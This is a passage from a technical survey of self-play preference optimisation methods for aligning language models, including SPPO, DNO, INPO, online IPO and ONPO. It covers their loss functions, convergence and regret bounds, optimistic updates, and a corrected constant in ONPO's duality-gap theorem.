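Wu and colleagues prefer a separate target for each response because a loss on differences only controls the gap between two responses. With one pair per prompt, training can lower the probability of both responses as long as the loser's falls further, and they cite work in which DPO barely changed the winner's probability. If the judge is certain about a pair, their two-response version of SPPO pushes the winner's log-ratio towards η/2 and the loser's towards −η/2. The weakness of a loss on differences comes from sparse data, since differences over all pairs would determine the whole policy.

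Rosset, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Nash Optimization*, fit the differences. Let d be the change in the log-odds of y against y′ when the policy moves from π_t to a candidate π. Their loss is the cross-entropy between a target p and a prediction q,

−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q), with p = σ(r_t(y) − r_t(y′)) and q = σ(d/η).

The loss is smallest when q = p, which means d = η(r_t(y) − r_t(y′)), as the update requires. This holds for each pair separately, so the pairs can come from any source, including a stronger model. The source affects only how much data training needs. With N pairs in a round, Rosset and colleagues bound the average squared total variation distance between the learned policy and the exact update by a multiple of C_t/N. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to the same set of responses. The factor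 C_t is large when few of the training pairs show where the two policies differ. The bound assumes that the model can represent the exact update. Rosset and colleagues expect the errors from each round to add to the gap of the averaged policy.

They also point out that each exact update beats its predecessor:

J(π_{t+1}, π_t) ≥ 1/2 + KL(π_{t+1} ‖ π_t)/η.

This is because π_{t+1} maximises η⟨r_t, π⟩ − KL(π ‖ π_t), and staying at π_t would score η/2. They call this monotonic improvement, but it does not guarantee progress towards equilibrium. In the running example, the step with η = 0.5 produces a policy that beats the old one 50.2% of the time but, as computed earlier, has a larger duality gap.

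The version of DNO used in the experiments is simpler. For each prompt, the current model writes five responses, and GPT-4-Turbo writes a sixth and scores all six on a six-point scale. Training uses pairs in which the better response scores 5 or 6 and the worse one scores at least two points lower, or at least one point lower if the current model wrote the better response. The loss is DPO's, with π_t as the reference, so the procedure is a form of iterative DPO. Because each response gets a single numerical score, the resulting preferences among the six responses to a prompt cannot be cyclic.

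DPO's loss is the DNO loss with p set to 1. Win rates differ by at most 1, so the true p is never above σ(1) ≈ 0.73. To bring p closer to 1, Rosset and colleagues multiply both the win rates and 1/η by a constant c. This leaves the exact update unchanged but makes p equal to σ(c(r_t(y) − r_t(y′))). With c = 10, a win-rate difference of 0.5 gives p ≈ 0.993, but a difference of 0.15 gives only 0.82. Raising c further would weaken their error bound, so they drop the pairs with small differences instead.

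They conclude that a carefully designed iterative DPO could approach the Nash equilibrium. There is a good argument for something close to this if both responses are independent draws from π_t and the judge's verdicts are random with the true win probabilities. DPO then fits Bradley-Terry scores R_t, and setting the derivative of its loss to zero gives, for every response y,

the average of σ(R_t(y) − R_t(y′)) over y′ drawn from π_t = r_t(y).

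The left side increases with R_t(y), so the fitted scores rank the responses in the same order as their win rates against π_t. When the win rates are near 1/2, differences between them are about a quarter of the differences in score, because σ(z) ≈ 1/2 + z/4. In the running example, A's and C's fitted scores are 0.49 and 0.61 above B's, and their win rates are 0.12 and 0.15 above B's. Iterative DPO therefore acts here like the multiplicative update with about four times the step size. This argument does not cover the filtered pairs or the responses from GPT-4-Turbo.

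### Learning from single verdicts: INPO and online IPO

INPO needs no win-rate estimates at all. It starts from the update for the KL-regularised game, where the payoff's gradient is r_t(y) − β log(π_t(y)/π_ref(y)). Substituting this for r_t(y) gives

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1−ηβ) · π_ref(y)^(ηβ) · e^(η r_t(y)).

For a candidate policy π, define

g(y) = log π(y) − (1 − ηβ) log π_t(y) − ηβ log π_ref(y), and h(y, y′) = g(y) − g(y′).

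At π = π_{t+1}, h(y, y′) equals η(r_t(y) − r_t(y′)) for every pair. The exact update is therefore the only policy for which the following loss is zero:

L_t(π) = the average of (h(y, y′) − η(r_t(y) − r_t(y′)))² over independent y and y′ drawn from π_t.

Zhang and colleagues replace it with a loss that uses one verdict per pair. If y_w is the winner and y_l the loser, they minimise the average of

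(h(y_w, y_l) − η/2)².

The target is now η/2 for every pair, whether the winning response is much better or won by chance. The two losses provably differ only by a constant that does not depend on π, so they have the same minimiser.

The proof is short. Let s be 1 if y wins the comparison and −1 if y′ wins. Then h(y_w, y_l) = s · h(y, y′), and since s² = 1,

(h(y_w, y_l) − η/2)² = h(y, y′)² − η s h(y, y′) + η²/4.

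For a given pair, the average of s is 2P(y ≻ y′) − 1. Expanding L_t gives the same first term, a cross term of −2η(r_t(y) − r_t(y′)) h(y, y′), and a term without π. It remains to show that the cross terms have the same average, that is,

E[(2P(y ≻ y′) − 1)(g(y) − g(y′))] = 2 E[(r_t(y) − r_t(y′))(g(y) − g(y′))],

where E is the average over pairs from π_t.

The left side has one part with g(y) and one with g(y′). Averaging P(y ≻ y′) over y′ gives r_t(y), so the first part equals E[(2r_t(y) − 1) g(y)]. Swapping the names of y and y′ changes the sign of both 2P(y ≻ y′) − 1 and g(y) − g(y′), so the second part equals the first. The left side is therefore 4E[(r_t(y) − 1/2) g(y)].

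The right side expands to 4E[r_t(y) g(y)] − 4E[r_t(y)] E[g(y)], because y and y′ are independent. A policy wins half the time against itself, so the average of r_t(y) over π_t is 1/2. The right side therefore also equals 4E[(r_t(y) − 1/2) g(y)], which completes the proof.

In the running example, the exact update lowers B relative to C by 0.15η, even though B beats C in 80% of their direct comparisons. This happens because C usually beats A, which the policy gives half the time. Minimising the loss gives the same update because g assigns one number to each response, so all of C's comparisons affect g(C). If training used only pairs of B and C, the minimiser would instead raise B relative to C by 0.3η.

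Setting η = 1/β removes π_t from INPO's loss and gives the loss of IPO:

(log(π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)) − log(π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)) − 1/(2β))².

If the pairs came from a fixed π_t, the minimiser would be the best response to π_t in the regularised game. In *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024) instead draw new pairs from the current policy at every gradient step, a method they call online IPO. They differentiate the loss as though the sampling distribution were fixed (a stop-gradient). The expected gradient is then zero only at the equilibrium of the regularised game. They also prove that, up to a constant factor, the expected gradient step is the one a player would take to raise its own payoff against a copy of itself. These results show where the updates can stop, but, as Zhang and colleagues point out, they do not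 prove that the updates reach that point.

In their experiments, Calandriello and colleagues sampled two new responses for every prompt. They weighted the loss for each possible verdict by the probability the preference model gave it, instead of sampling one verdict. This reduces noise in the gradient without changing its expected value, so the sampling matched the theory.

Online DPO applies DPO's loss to the same kind of pairs, but it generally doesn't stop at the regularised equilibrium. With two responses, a uniform reference and a win rate of p for the first, it stops when the policy's log-odds of giving the first response equal log(p/(1 − p))/β. At p = 0.9 and β = 0.25, the policy then gives the first response 99.98% of the time, compared with 83% at the regularised equilibrium. Calandriello and colleagues proved that, with two responses, the two stopping points agree only at p = 1/2.

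### The number of comparisons

SPPO compares all K responses with one another, so the number of comparisons grows like K². In theory, INPO needs only one comparison for every two responses. In the INPO experiments, however, Zhang and colleagues sampled eight responses per prompt and used a tournament to choose the best and the worst. Four comparisons split the eight into winners and losers, three find the best of the winners, and three find the worst of the losers. A final comparison checks that the best beats the worst, for a total of 11 comparisons.

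For K responses, where K is a power of two, the tournament takes 3K/2 − 1 comparisons, while comparing every pair once takes K(K − 1)/2. With eight responses, the tournament takes 11 comparisons instead of 28, and with 64 it takes 95 instead of 2,016. This advantage disappears at the sizes used in experiments, since Wu and colleagues sampled five responses, which form only ten pairs.

SPPO may not need precise estimates of win rates. Wu and colleagues tried estimating them from only the highest- and lowest-scoring of the five responses. After three rounds, the model's length-corrected win rate on the AlpacaEval benchmark was 28.3%, compared with 28.5% when they used all five. Since they still used all five to choose the pair, the test doesn't show that fewer comparisons would be enough.

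### Training on the best and worst of eight

Zhang and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover the procedure they ran. They call sampling both responses from π_t "crucial" for the equivalence of the two losses. Their tournament starts with such samples, but the pair it selects is no longer two independent draws. They also drop the pair if the supposed best response loses the final comparison, which removes outcomes that the proof requires.

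To illustrate the effect with the running example, suppose all eight responses are drawn from (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and each comparison is decided independently at random using the stated win rates. One can then calculate exactly how often the tournament produces each pair and which policy minimises the loss. The table shows how much g rises for A and C relative to B.

| Training pairs | A relative to B | C relative to B |
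|---|---|---|
| Independent draws (the exact update) | 0.12η | 0.15η |
| Best and worst of eight | 0.28η | 0.34η |
| Best and worst of eight, after the final check | 0.33η | 0.46η |

The tournament preserves the order of the responses, and its main effect is like making the step size two to three times larger. The final check discards 46% of the pairs and shifts the update somewhat further towards C.

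Without the check and the KL penalty, an equilibrium that uses every response is still a fixed point. Every response wins half its comparisons there, so each comes out best as often as it comes out worst, and the pushes cancel. With the check, they no longer cancel exactly. In the earlier variant where A beats B with probability 0.95, the equilibrium is (2/7, 2/7, 3/7), and the check adds a spurious push of only about 0.005η between A and B. This suggests that the selection matters less than its conflict with the proof implies, though a game with three responses can't establish what happens with a language model.

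A judge that always names the more likely winner could do more damage, because the proof requires verdicts drawn at random with the true probabilities. With such a judge, win rates of 0.95 and 0.8 both become 1, so the losses correspond to a different game. In the same variant, the equilibrium of that game is the uniform policy, which has a duality gap of 0.10 in the original game.

There is little direct evidence from language models. Zhang and colleagues do not compare their tournament with independent pairs. Rosset and colleagues tested a related filter by running ordinary DPO on a fixed dataset, once with all 63,000 pairs and once with the 42,000 that had a large margin. The win rate on AlpacaEval was 11.6% with the filtered data and 9.6% with the full set, so dropping pairs with small margins can help in practice. *DCRM* (2025) calls pairing the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring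 one the conventional method. It proposes choosing pairs by a different measure, after finding that higher values of this measure correlated with better training results. Neither work measures the distance to an equilibrium.

A different label would remove the conflict. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (Zhou, Fazel and Du, 2025) uses a loss in which the judge compares both y and y′ with a response y″ from the opponent's policy. The target is η times the first verdict minus the second, counting a win as 1 and a loss as 0. If y″ is a fresh draw from π_t, the target's average is η(r_t(y) − r_t(y′)) for every pair, however the trainers chose it. They could then keep the best and worst of eight, making two extra comparisons in place of the final check. Each label would be noisy, though, because it depends on a single response from the opponent.

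Independent sampling has its own weakness, because it rarely produces responses that have low probability under the model. Nan and colleagues proved that INPO can therefore need a number of samples exponential in 1/β, as a later section discusses.

### Stopping before the minimum

The guarantees for SPPO and INPO assume that each round ends at the exact minimiser of its loss. In practice, trainers take a limited number of gradient steps in each round. Zhou and colleagues point out that the resulting errors accumulate over the rounds and that the theory usually omits them.

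Let e_t(y) be the error that round t adds to the log-probability of y, so that π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) · exp(η r_t(y) + e_t(y)). This is the exact update for the payoff r_t(y) + e_t(y)/η, so the errors add up over the rounds just as the win rates do. If the largest and smallest errors in each round differ by at most δ, they can add roughly 2δ/η to the bound on the averaged policy's duality gap. The theory makes η smaller as the number of rounds grows, so δ has to shrink faster than η for this extra term to vanish.

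Some of these errors are harmless. For example, if training stops when every log-ratio has changed by half the intended amount, the result is the exact update with half the step size. Errors do harm when they differ between responses for reasons unrelated to the responses' win rates. Such errors are likely in a neural network, because a gradient step that changes the probability of one response also changes the probabilities of others with similar wording.

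Judging by the published settings, these methods seem to depend on stopping early. Wu and colleagues set η to 1,000 and train for three rounds. Each round is one pass over about 20,000 prompts in batches of 64, or roughly 300 gradient steps. For three rounds and the earlier value of D = 139, the regret analysis gives a step size of about 19. In the running example, an exact update with η = 1,000 would put almost all the probability on C, which is the greedy best response that self-play is supposed to avoid. INPO's settings correspond to η = 200 and β ≈ 0.0017, and with π_t as the reference, its exact update would put more than 99% of the probability on C.

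How far the model moves in a round therefore probably depends more on the optimiser's learning rate and the number of gradient steps than on η. The practical version of DNO has no exact minimum, because DPO's loss keeps falling as the log-odds grow when a response appears only as the winner of its pair. Training therefore always stops early. Online IPO avoids the inner minimisation by drawing new pairs after each gradient step. Zhou and colleagues choose their sampling so that one gradient step makes the whole update for a policy with a separate parameter for each response.

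## How predicting the next payoff speeds up convergence

The 1/√T rate comes from a regret bound that holds against any opponent, even one that changes its play abruptly to hurt the learner. In self-play the opponent is a copy of the learner, and small steps change its policy only slightly each round, so the win rates in one round are a good forecast of those in the next. Optimistic updates use this forecast, which makes the duality gap of the average policy fall at a 1/T rate.

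### Two steps per round

Optimistic OMD keeps two policies. The learner plays π_t, and an auxiliary policy ρ_t, which never plays, accumulates the payoffs seen so far. Before round t the learner forms a prediction m_t(y) of each response's win rate. It then takes one step along the prediction and, after the round, another along the observed payoff:

π_t = the policy π that maximises η⟨m_t, π⟩ − KL(π ‖ ρ_t),

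ρ_{t+1} = the policy π that maximises η⟨r_t, π⟩ − KL(π ‖ ρ_t).

Both steps start from the auxiliary policy ρ_t, so it is updated only with observed payoffs, not predicted ones. Rakhlin and Sridharan analysed this rule in *Optimization, Learning, and Games with Predictable Sequences* (2013) for any prediction the learner can compute from past rounds or side information. They described an earlier form in *Online Learning with Predictable Sequences* (2012).

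In self-play the natural prediction is the previous payoff, m_t = r_{t−1}. There is no previous payoff in the first round, so let r_0(y) = 1/2 for every response, which makes π_1 equal to ρ_1. With KL as the distance, both steps have the exponential form derived earlier:

π_t(y) ∝ ρ_t(y) · e^(η r_{t−1}(y)) and ρ_{t+1}(y) ∝ ρ_t(y) · e^(η r_t(y)).

The next played policy takes a further step along r_t from ρ_{t+1}, so π_{t+1}(y) ∝ ρ_t(y) · e^(2η r_t(y)). The first formula also gives ρ_t(y) ∝ π_t(y) · e^(−η r_{t−1}(y)). Substituting this removes the auxiliary policy:

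π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) · exp(η(2r_t(y) − r_{t−1}(y))).

This rule is called optimistic multiplicative weights (OMWU) or optimistic Hedge. Unrolling it back to the start gives the exponent η(r_1 + … + r_{t−1} + 2r_t), which is the exponent of ordinary Hedge with the latest payoff counted twice.

Other predictions also work. *Fast Convergence of Regularized Learning in Games* (Syrgkanis, Luo and colleagues, 2015) allows averages over the last H rounds and averages that discount older rounds geometrically, but these require smaller steps. Rakhlin and Sridharan showed that Mirror Prox, an older optimisation method, is the case in which the learner uses the payoff measured at the auxiliary policy as its prediction. This extragradient update needs a second set of comparisons in every round, whereas the optimistic update reuses the last set.

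### Why looking ahead helps

The exponent 2r_t − r_{t−1} equals r_t + (r_t − r_{t−1}), the latest win rates plus their change from the previous step. It is a straight-line forecast of r_{t+1}, the win rates against the policy that the update will produce.

To see why that is the right thing to forecast, suppose the learner somehow knew r_{t+1}. The identity behind the earlier regret bound holds for an update with any payoff u. Subtracting its value at the new policy π_{t+1} from its value at another policy π gives

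η⟨u, π − π_{t+1}⟩ = KL(π ‖ π_t) − KL(π ‖ π_{t+1}) − KL(π_{t+1} ‖ π_t),

where ⟨u, π − π_{t+1}⟩ is short for ⟨u, π⟩ − ⟨u, π_{t+1}⟩. Now let u = r_{t+1} and let π be a Nash policy π⋆. The left side becomes η(J(π⋆, π_{t+1}) − 1/2), which cannot be negative, so

KL(π⋆ ‖ π_{t+1}) ≤ KL(π⋆ ‖ π_t) − KL(π_{t+1} ‖ π_t).

Every such update would bring the policy closer to equilibrium, whereas the plain update moves it further away if the equilibrium gives every response positive probability. The learner can't perform this update directly, because r_{t+1} depends on the policy it is trying to compute. The optimistic update therefore uses the forecast in place of r_{t+1}.

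In the running example, we can treat the policy's deviation from uniform as a short arrow in a plane when the policy is near the uniform equilibrium. The win rates push the arrow's tip at a right angle to the arrow, by ε = 0.1√3 · η times its length. At η = 0.5, ε is about 0.087. By Pythagoras, a plain update multiplies the length by √(1 + ε²) ≈ 1.0037, so the error grows by about 0.37% a round.

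The optimistic update takes its sideways push from a point slightly further round the circle, so the push also points slightly inwards. Solving the linearised rule gives a factor of

√((1 + √(1 − 4ε²))/2) ≈ 0.9962,

so the error shrinks by about 0.38% a round. The policy still circles, taking about 72 rounds per lap, but the KL distance falls by about 42% over a lap instead of rising by 72%. Halving the length of the arrow takes about 183 rounds. Both rates are close to ε²/2 for small steps, so an optimistic learner that halves its step size needs about four times as many rounds for the same progress.

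The same thing happens further from equilibrium, after a poor first update. From (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), still with η = 0.5, the KL distance from the uniform policy goes from 0.0702 to 0.0720, then to 0.0707 and 0.0703. The distance rises at first because the first update has no earlier win rates to subtract, which makes it a plain update of twice the size. The duality gap meanwhile rises from 0.12 to 0.16 because it also depends on where the policy is on its circle.

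### A regret bound with a negative term

The general proof needs two measures of change. Let Δr_t be the largest change in any response's win rate between rounds t − 1 and t. Let Δπ_t be the sum, over all responses, of the absolute change in probability between the same two rounds. Then the optimistic update with the previous payoff as its prediction satisfies

Reg_T ≤ D/η + η Σ (Δr_t)² − (1/(4η)) Σ (Δπ_t)²,

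where the first sum runs over t = 1, …, T, the second over t = 2, …, T, and D is again the largest KL distance of any policy from π_1. Syrgkanis and colleagues call a bound of this form "regret bounded by variation in utilities". In the corresponding bound for plain OMD, the positive term contains the size of the payoffs themselves, so it keeps growing even when the payoffs stop changing.

For the KL case, the bound follows from the identity in the last subsection. Write v_t = r_t − r_{t−1}, so that the optimistic update uses u = r_t + v_t. The learner's shortfall against π in the next round is ⟨r_{t+1}, π − π_{t+1}⟩, and r_{t+1} = u + v_{t+1} − v_t. The shortfall therefore equals the sum of three parts:

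- (1/η) · [KL(π ‖ π_t) − KL(π ‖ π_{t+1}) − KL(π_{t+1} ‖ π_t)],
- ⟨v_{t+1}, π − π_{t+1}⟩ − ⟨v_t, π − π_t⟩,
- ⟨v_t, π_{t+1} − π_t⟩.

When one adds up the rounds, the second part and the first two KL terms cancel except at the ends. The ends contribute at most D/η plus a term that η(Δr_T)² covers. Each update leaves behind

⟨v_t, π_{t+1} − π_t⟩ − KL(π_{t+1} ‖ π_t)/η.

The inner product is at most Δr_t · Δπ_{t+1}, and Pinsker's inequality gives KL(π_{t+1} ‖ π_t) ≥ (Δπ_{t+1})²/2. We also have Δr_t · Δπ_{t+1} ≤ η(Δr_t)² + (Δπ_{t+1})²/(4η), because the difference between the two sides is a square. The remaining terms are therefore at most η(Δr_t)² − (Δπ_{t+1})²/(4η), as the bound requires.

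The constant in the negative term varies between sources. Syrgkanis and colleagues proved the bound with 1/(8η) for optimistic OMD with general distances. They proved it with 1/(4η) for optimistic follow-the-regularised-leader, a related family of rules that maximise the sum of all past payoffs plus the prediction, minus a penalty. With KL the two families give the same update, so the better constant, 1/(4η), applies.

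The bound holds against any opponent, but it is smaller when the opponent is more predictable. If the win rates can jump by up to 1 in every round, the positive term can reach ηT, so the learner again needs small steps. With η = √(D/T), the regret is then at most 2√(DT), about 2.8 times the bound for plain OMD. Bad forecasts therefore increase the bound by only a constant factor, as Rakhlin and Sridharan noted in 2012, provided the learner chose small steps in advance.

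A player who doesn't know whether the opponent will cooperate needs a step size that adapts. In their 2013 paper, Rakhlin and Sridharan reduce the step as prediction errors accumulate and mix a little of the uniform policy into the auxiliary policy, which adds a factor of log T to some of the bounds. Syrgkanis and colleagues restart the learner with a smaller step whenever the accumulated change in payoffs passes a threshold that doubles each time. Self-play needs neither method because the trainer controls both players.

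### Cancellation in self-play

In self-play, payoffs change only because the policy changes. For any response y,

r_t(y) − r_{t−1}(y) = Σ P(y ≻ y′) · (π_t(y′) − π_{t−1}(y′)), summed over y′.

The win probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so the right side is at most Δπ_t in absolute value, and hence Δr_t ≤ Δπ_t. If η ≤ 1/2, then η ≤ 1/(4η), and from the second round on the negative term in the regret bound is at least as large as the positive one. Only the first round's η(Δr_1)² ≤ η is left:

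Reg_T ≤ D/η + η.

This does not depend on T. The total regret stays below a fixed number however long training lasts. Since the gap of the average policy is 2 · Reg_T/T,

DualGap(π̄) ≤ 2(D/η + η)/T,

which is (4D + 1)/T at η = 1/2. Halving this bound takes twice as many rounds, where the earlier one took four times as many, and the step size no longer has to shrink as T grows.

Rakhlin and Sridharan proved the 1/T rate for two players in any zero-sum game. They were answering a question from Daskalakis, Deckelbaum and Kim, who had found the first method with nearly this rate, but it required the two players to coordinate their rounds carefully. With two separate learners, each learner's negative term cancels the other's positive term, while in symmetric self-play both terms come from the same learner.

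Preference games allow a slightly better constant. The changes in probability sum to zero, so subtracting 1/2 from every P(y ≻ y′) in the formula above does not change the result. The resulting factors lie between −1/2 and 1/2, which gives Δr_t ≤ Δπ_t/2. The terms then cancel for step sizes up to 1, and Δr_1 is at most 1/2. At η = 1 the bound becomes (2D + 1/2)/T.

In the earlier example of a 200-token response, with D ≈ 139, plain updates need roughly 28,000 rounds to guarantee a gap of 0.1. Optimistic updates need about 5,600 rounds for the same guarantee at η = 1/2, and 2,800 at η = 1. The reduction grows as the required gap shrinks, because the number of rounds is proportional to 1/gap instead of 1/gap².

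Predicting the next payoff saves no rounds when low accuracy is enough. The optimistic bound (2D + 1/2)/T falls below the plain bound √(2D/T) only after about 2D + 1 rounds, when both are still close to 1, the largest possible gap. With three rounds, the optimistic bound is informative only if D is below 1.25, compared with 1.5 for the plain bound. The faster rate therefore applies to long training runs and does not by itself imply anything about runs of three to five rounds that start from an ordinary language model.

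Optimism can also steady learning in games that are not zero-sum. Syrgkanis and colleagues simulated an auction with four bidders and four items, in which each bidder wanted only one item, valued it at 20 and bid a whole number from 1 to 20. With ordinary Hedge at η = 0.1, the expected bids repeatedly rose and collapsed. With optimistic Hedge, the bids were much steadier, and the largest regret and total regret were both far lower. The average welfare hardly differed, so lower regret did not produce a better allocation of the items.

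### ONPO: one dataset and two fits

Optimistic Nash Policy Optimization (ONPO), the method that Zhang and colleagues proposed in their 2025 paper, applies this update to language models. Both π_1 and ρ_1 are the model after supervised fine-tuning. Each round then has three steps:

1. Sample pairs of responses from the played policy π_t and have the judge pick a winner y_w and a loser y_l in each pair.
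2. Train ρ_{t+1} on these pairs by minimising the average of (log(π(y_w)/ρ_t(y_w)) − log(π(y_l)/ρ_t(y_l)) − η/2)² over π.
3. Train π_{t+1} on the same pairs with the same loss, but with ρ_{t+1} in place of ρ_t.

After the last round, ONPO returns the latest played policy.

The loss is the same as INPO's, except that it drops the term that pulls the policy toward the reference model and uses the auxiliary policy as the starting point. The proof that single verdicts are enough still applies, because it holds for any starting point. Both fits use r_t, first as the observed payoff and then as the prediction for round t + 1, so one dataset serves both. A round of ONPO therefore needs as many comparisons as a round of INPO, but two training runs.

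If both fits were exact, the auxiliary policy's log-probabilities would be the average of ρ_t's and π_{t+1}'s, up to a constant, so a trainer could compute them from existing models. But ρ_t is itself such an average, so this calculation soon involves every earlier policy. The extra fit compresses all of them into one network.

Zhang and colleagues' experiments do not balance the two steps as the theory assumes. Starting from Llama-3 8B, they train the auxiliary policy for two passes over the data in each round and the played policy for one. Starting from Mistral 7B, they do the reverse. When training stops well before the minimum, the number of passes affects how far a policy moves, so the latest payoff may not count exactly twice. They also select pairs with INPO's tournament of eight responses.

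### The constant in ONPO's theorem

Zhang and colleagues state that, with η = min{1/2, √D}, the average policy satisfies DualGap(π̄) ≤ 4√D/T. Their proof uses the cancellation above to bound the regret by D/η + η, then replaces this bound with 2√D. That replacement is correct when η = √D, which requires D ≤ 1/4. For larger D, the step size is 1/2, so the regret is at most 2D + 1/2 and the gap is at most (4D + 1)/T. The formula 4√D/T appears in both the first preprint, from February 2025, and the version published at NeurIPS.

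The case D ≤ 1/4 never occurs. With at least two possible responses, the starting policy gives one of them a probability of 1/2 or less, so D is at least log 2 ≈ 0.69. The correct bound from this proof is therefore always (4D + 1)/T. The rate in T is the same, but the constant matters for language models, where D is large. At D = 139, the printed formula gives a gap of at most 0.1 after about 470 rounds, while the corrected one requires about 5,600.

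No proof can establish the printed formula, because a lower bound contradicts it. Tsuchiya (2025), in *Tight Regret Upper and Lower Bounds for Optimistic Hedge*, constructed games in which optimistic Hedge, starting from a uniform policy over n options, must have a regret of nearly (log n)/η. In the symmetric version, one response beats each of the others with probability 1/2 + Δ, and the others beat each other with probability 1/2. This is a valid preference game that also fits the Bradley-Terry model.

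When Δ is small, the log-probability of the best response rises in each round by about η times its advantage over the learner's current policy. That advantage is exactly the round's regret. The log-probability must rise by log n for the probability to go from 1/n to nearly 1, so the total regret must be about (log n)/η, which explains the lower bound. Tsuchiya lets Δ shrink as T grows, slowly enough that the probability still gets close to 1, and the difference between the total regret and (log n)/η then vanishes.

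For a uniform start over n responses, D = log n, so at ONPO's step size of 1/2 the gap in this game is close to 4D/T for large T. This exceeds the printed bound of 4√D/T when D > 1, that is, with three or more responses. With 1,000 responses, T times the gap approaches 27.6, which is within the corrected bound of 28.6 but above the printed bound of 10.5.

Tsuchiya's upper bound is close to the lower bound. If two players have m and n options, their payoffs lie between −1 and 1, and both use a step size of 1/2, their regrets sum to at most 2 log(mn) + 1. The lower bound on the sum is 2 log(mn), minus a term that vanishes as T grows. This applies to a preference game with 2P(y ≻ y′) − 1 as the payoff. A step size of 1/2 on that scale is η = 1 on the scale used here, and the upper bound becomes the earlier (2D + 1/2)/T for a uniform start.

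In general games, Tsuchiya improves the upper bound by letting each player know how many options the other has. This helps most when the players have very different numbers of options, but in a preference game the numbers are always equal. Tsuchiya's upper and lower bounds on each player's own regret don't match. In symmetric self-play they match to leading order, because the players have equal regret and so each has half the sum of their regrets.

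These lower bounds apply only to optimistic Hedge, so another rule might depend less on the number of responses. Follow-the-leader, which always plays the best response to the whole history, has constant regret in Tsuchiya's hard game but linear regret in others. There is less room to improve the dependence on T. Tsuchiya cites a result of Daskalakis and colleagues that no method in which each player learns only from its own payoffs can beat a rate of 1/T in general zero-sum games.

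### Average and last policy

The 1/T theorem applies to the average policy, but ONPO returns the last one. The theorem is limited to the average because it relies on regret, which is a sum over rounds. A bound on this sum limits how often and how badly the learner can fall short overall, but a poor policy in round T adds at most 1/2 to it, so the last policy can be poor even when the bound holds. The step from regret to the duality gap also works only for the average policy.

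For η below 1, the cancellation leaves part of the negative term. Since regret in self-play is never negative, this remainder limits how much the individual policies can move. At η = 1/2, the sum of the squares of Δπ_t over all rounds after the first is at most about 5.3D + 0.3. The policy therefore has to slow down, unlike the plain learner in the running example, which keeps circling. But slow movement doesn't prove that the gap is small, because a policy also moves slowly while a good response still has a tiny probability.

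In the first preprint, Zhang and colleagues conceded that the last policy of plain self-play might not converge without a KL penalty in the payoff. The published version adds a theorem that ONPO's last policy converges exponentially fast if the Nash policy is unique and η ≤ 1/8. Both theorems assume exact win rates, but with sampled verdicts, the noise in r_t − r_{t−1} does not shrink as the policy settles.

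### Why a KL penalty breaks the proof

ONPO works on the original preference game, without a reference model. In the KL-regularised game, the learner would use the payoff r_t(y) − β log(π_t(y)/π_ref(y)), which changes from one round to the next by

r_t(y) − r_{t−1}(y) − β log(π_t(y)/π_{t−1}(y)).

The reference policy drops out, but a logarithm remains. The cancellation requires the largest change in any response's payoff to be at most a constant multiple of Δπ_t, and no constant works for the logarithm. For example, if the probability of a rare response doubles from one in a million to two in a million, this adds only about 0.000002 to Δπ_t, but at β = 0.1 it changes the response's payoff by 0.07. If nothing else changes and η = 1/2, the positive term is about 0.0024 and the negative term is about 2 × 10⁻¹².

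Zhang and colleagues give this as a reason for leaving the penalty out. The difficulty may lie more in the proof than in the algorithm, since the proof uses the worst response, however rarely the model gives it. When steps are small, the sum of the squared log changes, each weighted by its response's probability, is about twice the KL divergence between successive policies. The regret analysis contains a negative term of that kind, so a finer argument might recover the cancellation for small β. Other methods avoid the problem by putting the penalty into the update.

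They also argue that the penalty is unnecessary because the update already keeps each policy close to the one before. Without the penalty, the equilibrium's guarantee again covers rivals far from the reference, and the bound no longer depends on B. But many small updates can still move the policy far from where it started. If 51% of people prefer the first of two responses, ONPO's exact update with η = 1/2 and a uniform start raises the log-odds of that response by 0.005 a round. After 1,000 rounds, the model gives that response more than 99% of the time, compared with 73% under the penalty in the earlier example.

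## Convergence of the final policy when it is held near a reference model

The KL penalty makes the regret proof for optimistic updates harder, but it helps when the last policy, rather than the average, has to converge. In a cyclic game, updates without the penalty move the policy around the equilibrium, and adding the penalty also pulls the policy inward. However, the policy then converges to π_β, the equilibrium of the regularised game, rather than to the Nash policy of the original game.

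### The inward pull

For any two policies p and q, the win rates satisfy

J(p, p) − J(p, q) − J(q, p) + J(q, q) = 1/2 − 1 + 1/2 = 0.

This is equivalent to ⟨r_p − r_q, p − q⟩ = 0, where r_p(y) and r_q(y) are the win rates of y against p and q. When a policy changes, the resulting change in win rates is orthogonal to the change in policy, so the win rates alone do not pull the policy towards an equilibrium that uses every response.

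The penalty adds one. Write u_t(y) = r_t(y) − β log(π_t(y)/π_ref(y)) for the regularised payoff that INPO uses. The formula for π_β implies that this payoff is the same for every response when the current policy is π_β. Subtracting that constant payoff from u_t and using the right-angle identity gives

⟨u_t, π_β − π_t⟩ = β (KL(π_β ‖ π_t) + KL(π_t ‖ π_β)).

So moving towards π_β always helps, and it helps more the further away the policy is. The same line proves that the equilibrium is unique. If π_t were a second equilibrium, u_t would also be constant, so the left side would be zero and both divergences would be zero too. Munos and colleagues prove uniqueness with essentially this cancellation.

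With infinitely small steps, the pull would shrink KL(π_β ‖ π_t) at least as fast as e^(−βs), where s is the sum of the step sizes. A step of finite size also overshoots, because it follows the payoff at the old policy while the policy is already moving. For OMD on the regularised payoff,

KL(π_β ‖ π_{t+1}) ≤ (1 − ηβ) KL(π_β ‖ π_t) + overshoot,

where the overshoot is roughly η²/2 times the variance of u_t(y) over responses drawn from π_t. The pull is proportional to η and the overshoot to η², so a small enough step always makes progress. The four updates below differ mainly in how they deal with the overshoot.

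### Shrinking the steps: INPO

Recall INPO's exact update, which is OMD on u_t:

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1−ηβ) · π_ref(y)^(ηβ) · e^(η r_t(y)).

For the last policy, Zhang and colleagues prove that

KL(π_β ‖ π_{t+1}) ≤ (1 − ηβ) KL(π_β ‖ π_t) + 8η²C², with C = max(βB, 1).

B is the assumed bound on |log(π(y)/π_ref(y))| from the average-policy theorem. With a constant step, the bound levels off at 8ηC²/β. With steps that shrink as η_t = 2/(β(t + 2)), it becomes

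KL(π_β ‖ π_T) ≤ 32C²/(β²(T + 1)).

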